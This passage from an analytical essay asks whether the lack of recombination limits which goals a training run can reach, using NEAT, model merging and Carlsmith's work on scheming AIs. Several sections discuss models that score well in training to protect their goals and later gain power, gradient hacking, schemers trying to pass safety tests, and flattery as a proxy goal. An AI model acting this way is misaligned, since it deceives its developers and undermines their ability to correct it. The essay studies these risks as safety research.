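Gilestro tested interacting parts in a simulation of 60 genotypes, each with 12 loci, on a rugged landscape. Without recombination, the population got stuck on local peaks. But the loci have fixed positions and the alleles stay intact, so the problems of alignment and blending don't arise in the simulation. Gilestro acknowledges that nobody yet has a way to measure how strongly two real skills in a network depend on each other.

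When NEAT evolves a neural network, a new unit or connection often lowers the network's score until mutation has adjusted its weights. NEAT protects such networks by dividing the population into species, so that each network competes mainly with others of similar structure. In runs that started with random structures, 5 per cent failed with this protection and 25 per cent without it. However, networks from different species almost never mated, so new parts got past their harmful stage through further mutation within a protected lineage. This is more like tunnelling through a fitness valley than joint assembly by recombination.

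Joint assembly could have occurred when M2N2 evolved networks from random weights, since the networks exchanged whole blocks of weights and crossover with enough diversity did better than mutation alone. Abrantes and colleagues did not trace which blocks came from which parent or test whether the blocks had been useful in that parent. Demonstrating joint assembly would require showing that two parents each held part of a mechanism, that neither part lowered the loss alone, and that the merged network worked because it had both.

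Averaging can do this in principle, as in the earlier example with four weights, but only if the parent networks keep their unused parts until they merge. A real network might keep such a part if it had another use, much as a population can keep an allele for a different benefit until its partner allele arrives.

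## What the difference implies for which goals a training run can reach

The objection from mixing holds that evolution's success with small steps is weak evidence about which goals training can build. Stated in full, the argument has three steps:

1. Evolution assembled complex traits partly through recombination.
2. An ordinary training run has no recombination.
3. Evolution's record therefore overstates how easily training can reach goals that need many parts.

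The first two steps are broadly right. The third doesn't follow if training gets the same benefits in another way, or if recombination did little to assemble the traits in question.

### Where the argument has force

When every part of a trait is useful alone, recombination only brings the parts together sooner. But a long enough delay can put a trait out of reach in practice, so some complex traits may have evolved only because recombination sped up the process.

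A training run avoids this delay because each gradient step improves many weights at once in the only copy of the network. For parts that are useful alone, a run can probably reach more in a given number of steps than evolution's record suggests.

Parts that are useful only together are harder for both processes, and frequent recombination can practically prevent a population from acquiring them.

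| How the parts pay | What recombination does | What a single run does |
|---|---|---|
| Each part pays alone | Combines them sooner | Improves them in the same steps |
| One part pays alone, and the next pays once the first is present | Often combines them sooner | Adds them in that order |
| The parts pay only together | Speeds up the crossing or blocks it | Depends on the starting weights, noise and other uses for the parts |

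The argument is strong only for the last row. Even there, a gradient has an advantage over mutation because a weight can take any value, whereas a genome either has an allele or lacks it. All the parts of a mechanism can therefore be weakly present at once.

Suppose a network's loss is (1 − p)², where p is the product of k weights, plus the earlier penalty of 0.1 times the square of each weight. If every weight starts at 0.1, the first term pulls each one up and the penalty pulls it down:

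| Number of parts (k) | Pull upward | Pull downward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.020 | The weights grow |
| 3 | 0.01998 | 0.020 | The pulls almost balance, and the weights slowly shrink |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | The weights shrink |

In the example, training can strengthen two faint parts together because an update changes many weights at once, so neither change has to be useful alone. Some people argue that training can therefore build algorithms that evolution could not, but each additional part makes the upward pull about ten times weaker. Larger starting weights would help, and without the penalty all the weights would eventually grow. A mechanism with many interdependent parts is still much harder to start than one with two.

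### Performing well for ulterior reasons

*Scheming AIs* examines models that score well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls schemers. For example, a model might give helpful answers only because unhelpful ones would lead its developers to change its goals. Such a goal seems to need several parts. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023.

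Such a model needs at least three things:

- A long-term aim, which extends beyond the episode. An episode is the period over which training rewards the results of an action.
- Knowledge that it is in training and of how training works, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness.
- Enough planning ability to work out that a good score now serves the aim later.

Planning is useful for many tasks, so training rewards it. A model can also gain knowledge of training through ordinary learning. Carlsmith notes that a model trained to predict text already has much of the relevant general knowledge, though it may not yet apply that knowledge to itself.

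A long-term aim gets no direct reward, because results after the episode do not affect the score. It can also lower the score, as in Carlsmith's example of a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century.

The following made-up scores show how the three parts might interact:

| Parts present | Training score |
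|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Long-term aim | 48 |
| Planning | 60 |
| Planning and long-term aim | 57 |
| Planning and knowledge | 65 |
| All three | 68 |

The aim lowers the score until the other two parts are present and then raises it by 3, so it shows sign epistasis. The gain of 3 assumes that the model's previous goal did not quite match what training rewards, so that working for the reward, even with an ulterior motive, improves its score. This landscape still has an uphill path, because the score rises at each step if training adds planning, then knowledge, then the aim. Training can follow that path without a population or recombination.

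Gradient descent may have no path to the aim if acquiring it takes more than one small step. Carlsmith considers a model whose curiosity extends only to the end of the episode. Extending that curiosity slightly further might not produce a schemer, because the model might have no prospect of escaping modification within the longer period.

Suppose an episode lasts a day, and playing along with training serves only aims that extend at least a year. An aim that extended a month would distract the model from its task without giving it a reason to score well, so gradient descent would tend to shorten it again. A much longer aim and the reasoning that connects it to good performance would improve the score only together, so to reach them, gradient descent would have to cross a valley where the intermediate steps score worse.

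Recombination might help here if one network had the long aim and another had the reasoning. But the first network would also have to keep its aim while training penalized it, and both parents in the four-weight example faced the same difficulty.

### Ways around the missing link

A run can avoid the valley if the aim appears for another reason. In the gold-coin example, a model that wants coins over all time scores the same as one that wants them only within the episode, provided it never has to choose between coins now and coins later. The longer-term aim is then neutral, much like the hidden mutations in Trotter and colleagues' model, and it can remain until the model understands training.

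Carlsmith thinks this is the more common story about how schemers arise. Goals may have no time limit by default, since a goal such as solving a problem doesn't include one. Developers can respond by making the model choose between coins now and coins later, and penalizing it for choosing later. He warns that they may not think of every goal that lacks a time limit. They may also not know when the model begins to understand its training, after which it might choose correctly only to protect its goal.

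The other route is for SGD to create the long-term aim because the resulting scheming improves the score. This route requires a path of small improvements, and Carlsmith gives two reasons to doubt that one exists:

- He imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the strengths of his synapses seems likely to make the distant future his main concern.
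- A model may not store its goal separately from its skills and habits. If they are tangled together, SGD would have to change many of them before the new goal had any benefit.

Carlsmith doesn't consider these reasons decisive, because people have also had the intuition that eyes could not evolve. Some researchers expect SGD to find a path to almost any solution it would favour, because a network has so many weights to adjust. But evolution, he points out, presumably searches a space with many dimensions too. If it still missed some useful designs, then having many dimensions does not guarantee a path.

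In an intermediate case, one of a model's many drives concerns the distant future and causes a little scheming. SGD might then strengthen the circuits involved, because each small increase improves the score. Training would only have to amplify the combination of long-term drive and scheming, since it would already exist.

A training run also doesn't have to reach one particular goal to produce a schemer, because many ambitious goals could motivate scheming, such as acquiring gold coins or knowledge. Trotter and colleagues' populations similarly had many useful sets of four mutations available, so they were much more likely to acquire some useful set than any given one.

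Carlsmith compares schemers' goals to the Chinese restaurants in a neighbourhood with a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones. The nearest restaurant is probably Chinese, unless all the Chinese ones are on the far side of town. Similarly, schemers' goals must all be long-term, which could make them all hard for training to reach, while earlier training has already moved the model toward the goals it rewards directly. For example, a model that wants round gold objects may need only a small correction to want gold coins.

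The order in which the parts arrive could also matter. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses whether a child learns not to steal or only not to get caught stealing. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a five-year-old who tries both rules but is too young to predict when he will be caught. He keeps getting punished for stealing, so he settles on never stealing and doesn't discover that the other rule would work once he is older.

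Yudkowsky objects that this is a poor account of children because people have many built-in social instincts. But the mechanism could still operate in a training run. A model gains from making an exception for undetected cheating only once it can predict detection. If it has already stopped cheating by then, it may never try the exception and so never be rewarded for it. Reinforcement learning that keeps exploring unusual actions would weaken this protection.

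### What human goals are evidence of

Humans are the usual example of a product of evolution with unintended goals, but evolution did not write human goals directly into the genome. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasizes that evolution adjusts the machinery of learning, while the learning happens in each brain. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one step. Almost everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies.

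Human culture passes some learning to the next generation, which Pope uses to explain why human abilities grew so quickly after a slow start. The "sharp left turn" in his title is the prediction that an AI's abilities will make a similar jump while the methods for controlling it fail. He thinks the comparison is wrong because AI developers do not run billions of steps of learning, discard the result and then make one small change to the next learner, as happened in evolution before culture.

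Pope also rejects the usual inference from contraception. People in the ancestral environment and people today have different brains that learned from different experiences, so he considers them separate training runs rather than a single trained system that behaved well in one environment and badly in the next.

Both arguments are about the difference between genomes and brains, but they also weaken the objection about recombination. Although sex helped assemble the genes that shape human learning, a person's plans form in one brain, whose synapses never mix with anyone else's. People who plan decades ahead are therefore evidence that a single trajectory can reach goals with many parts, if it starts with suitable machinery. People do learn from each other, but a language model also learns from people, through what they have written.

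Carlsmith notes that some people adopt very long-term goals by reflecting on their tangled impulses and deciding what they really want. He cautions against expecting the same of AI, because many people never reflect in this way and many who do still choose short-term goals. Human examples show that a single learner can acquire such goals, but they are poor evidence of how often training would produce them.

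Pope argues that once we know why something happened in evolution, and that the cause is absent from AI development, we can learn nothing more about it from evolution. This is reasonable for the sudden growth of human abilities. But the comparison still has some use, because evolution shows that a search by small steps can build mechanisms that nobody specified.

### Simple proxies and intended goals

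Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to support a different conclusion. They argue in their book that building superhuman AI leads by default to losing control of it, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains. One reason they give is that training is likely to instil rough substitutes for the goals developers intend.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses why people enjoy sweet food instead of wanting to be healthy. To make people care about health itself, evolution would have needed genes for a concept of health, knowledge of how healthy food tastes and smells, and a connection between that knowledge and appetite. A liking for sugar only required genes that connected a taste to an existing reward system. The piece expects gradient descent to reach the easier solution too, and suggests that a drive to flatter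 users is an example.

Here the intended goal is the one with many parts, so if the lack of recombination makes such goals harder to reach, it strengthens Yudkowsky and Soares's case. The objection from mixing is therefore only limited reassurance, because an elaborate plan to deceive developers and a sophisticated concern for human welfare could both be hard for a training run to produce.

Training may be better than evolution at assembling both. According to the proposal to compare training with selective breeding, a dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a companion. A language model can learn such concepts from text before its developers try to shape its goals. In the health example, two of the three parts would then already be present, and only the connection to the model's motives would be missing.

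The same proposal suggests that training can make such connections, since some models recognize irrational beliefs in distressed users and gently guide them back to reality. But a model can understand a goal without adopting it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the training data may not distinguish between being helpful and making people say the model is helpful. When two goals get the same score on every example, selection based on that score can't favor either one, with or without recombination.

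*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the most important known difference between gradient descent and evolution as gradient descent's ability to take in far more patterns. In the conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky roughly estimates that only 7.5 of the human genome's 750 megabytes contain instructions for wiring the brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses.

In that conversation, Alexander and Yudkowsky also discuss evolution as a search that recombines many mutations at once, although each mutation first arises alone. According to Yudkowsky, even a fairly good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to become common enough for other mutations to build on it reliably, so evolution tends to make small additions to existing machinery. He thinks empathy may have begun this way, when brains that could already imitate other people's thoughts began to share some of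 the imagined feelings.

He concludes that gradient descent on a large network will not reproduce the human result, whatever the loss function. His argument concerns which goals are likely, and it does not imply that training can reach only simple ones. A wider channel for information could make complicated goals easier to reach, including unwanted ones.

### Rivals and partners in a population

Populations also affect which traits are worth having. An organism's fitness depends on what other organisms do, so detecting lies becomes more valuable as others get better at lying. Yudkowsky attributes part of human morality to such an arms race. Over a short period, selection on small mutations may resemble SGD, but over a long one it looks more like population-based training in which the networks compete with each other. An ordinary run on a fixed set of examples has no opponents, though developers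 can add them, for instance by training a model against copies of itself.

Recombination can also keep selection on different genes aligned. Each of an organism's two alleles at a locus normally has an even chance of entering any given sex cell, and recombination places an allele alongside different alleles of other genes in each generation. An allele therefore spreads most reliably by contributing to a fit organism.

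Some genes spread even though they make the organism less fit. One example is the t haplotype, a group of linked genes in mice that damages sperm that don't carry it. Its spread depends on a rearranged stretch of chromosome that prevents recombination from separating the genes. Recombination breaks up most groups of this kind, which makes it harder for genes to spread at the organism's expense.

Since a training run has no such reshuffling, some researchers ask whether parts of a network could protect themselves against updates, which is known as gradient hacking. The comparison with evolution is loose, because circuits do not reproduce separately within a network. A weight's slope measures how changing it affects the whole network's loss, so gradient descent will usually weaken a harmful circuit. It may leave the circuit in place if other parts have come to depend on it and weakening it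 even slightly would raise the loss. That would be another local minimum, and a network could reach it without any circuit having a goal of its own.

### Choosing among separate runs

Developers can create a population without mixing any weights by training several networks and continuing with the best one. Suppose a trait arises independently in each run with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one of 20 runs has it is

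1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The chance that the developer chooses a network with the trait depends on how the trait affects its score. If the other differences in score follow a normal distribution, the chances are:

| Effect of the trait on the score | Chance that the chosen network has it |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Raises it by one standard deviation | About 20% |
| Raises it above every network without the trait | 64% |

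Choosing among runs is much less effective for a goal with three parts, if each part arises independently in 5 per cent of runs. Only one run in 8,000 has all three, so the chance that at least one of 20 runs does is 0.25 per cent. The chance that each part appears in at least one of the 20 networks is 26 per cent, about 100 times as high. Ideal recombination could combine parts from different networks, but a developer who picks a single network cannot.

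The developer could also proceed in three rounds, starting 20 new runs each time from the best network so far. These 60 runs would assemble all three parts more than half the time, because each round can add any part still missing. This works only if each part raises the score enough for the developer to select the network that has it, and if the part survives later training. If the parts raise the score only in combination, the developer has no reason to keep a network with just one.

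Most developers would not attempt twenty independent full-sized runs. Pope explains that the best-known way to turn computing power into ability is to train one large model, using smaller ones to choose the settings. Checkpoints from a single run take less computing power, but they usually behave too similarly to count as separate attempts. Carlsmith recognizes that researchers also select when they keep the training methods that work best, but he thinks this selection is generally much weaker than gradient descent.

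Separate runs do produce some variety for selection to act on. Copies of BERT learned different rules from the same data, and Carlsmith cites reinforcement learning runs that succeeded or failed depending only on the random seed. Networks can differ in such ways even when their losses are similar. The pseudonymous writer kh argues in *kh's Shortform* that separate runs reach similar losses because many small random effects average out, not because every run finds the best possible weights. If two networks have the same loss but different goals, selecting by loss will not favour either goal.

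Developers can also select against a trait. Suppose 5 per cent of networks have an unwanted trait, and a safety test detects four out of five of them and never rejects a network without it. If the developer discards the networks that fail, the proportion with the trait falls to about 1 per cent. The remaining cases are all ones the test missed, which is a particular concern with schemers, because they would try to pass.

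### What later models inherit

In 2023, Pope said that developers trained each new model from scratch. Developers now also distil specialists into general models and train new specialists from those general models, so a trait can pass from one generation to the next. Pope considered it risky for AIs to keep refining their own training data, because the feedback could move them away from human values. But he thought the risk was manageable, because training a model to behave a certain way mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations.

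Merging models passes on their weights directly. The online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists adding task vectors among the parallels between evolution and machine learning. Whether a behaviour survives a merge depends on the method and on how many of the parent models have it.

Suppose a safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model scores 1.0. A mathematics specialist trained from it still scores 1.0, but a storytelling specialist has dropped to 0.2. If the score varied linearly with the weights, averaging the two specialists would give 0.6, while adding both task vectors to the base model would give 0.2. The same parents could thus produce a fairly cautious model or a careless one, depending on how they are merged.

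Suppose an unwanted trait has a strength of 0 in the base model and in three of four specialists, but 0.8 in the fourth. Averaging the four specialists' weights would reduce it to 0.2. If all four had acquired the trait through the same weight changes, averaging would leave it at 0.8. Averaging can therefore weaken a trait that one run acquired by accident, but it does not remove one that training produces every time.

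Behaviour need not follow the weights this neatly. When Gilestro merged models that had learned opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, the merged models did worse on those requests than either parent. A merge of two models with conflicting goals might likewise follow neither goal. But a merge can preserve behaviour that nobody selected for, as when Abrantes and colleagues' image generator kept its English ability.

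These experiments measured skills and conventions, not safety, but they suggest that a developer has to test a merged model itself rather than infer its safety from its parents' test results. The same applies to any hidden aims the parents might have. Merging could combine a long-term aim from one model with the reasoning to act on it from another, but only if each part had survived in its parent and the two still worked together after the merge.
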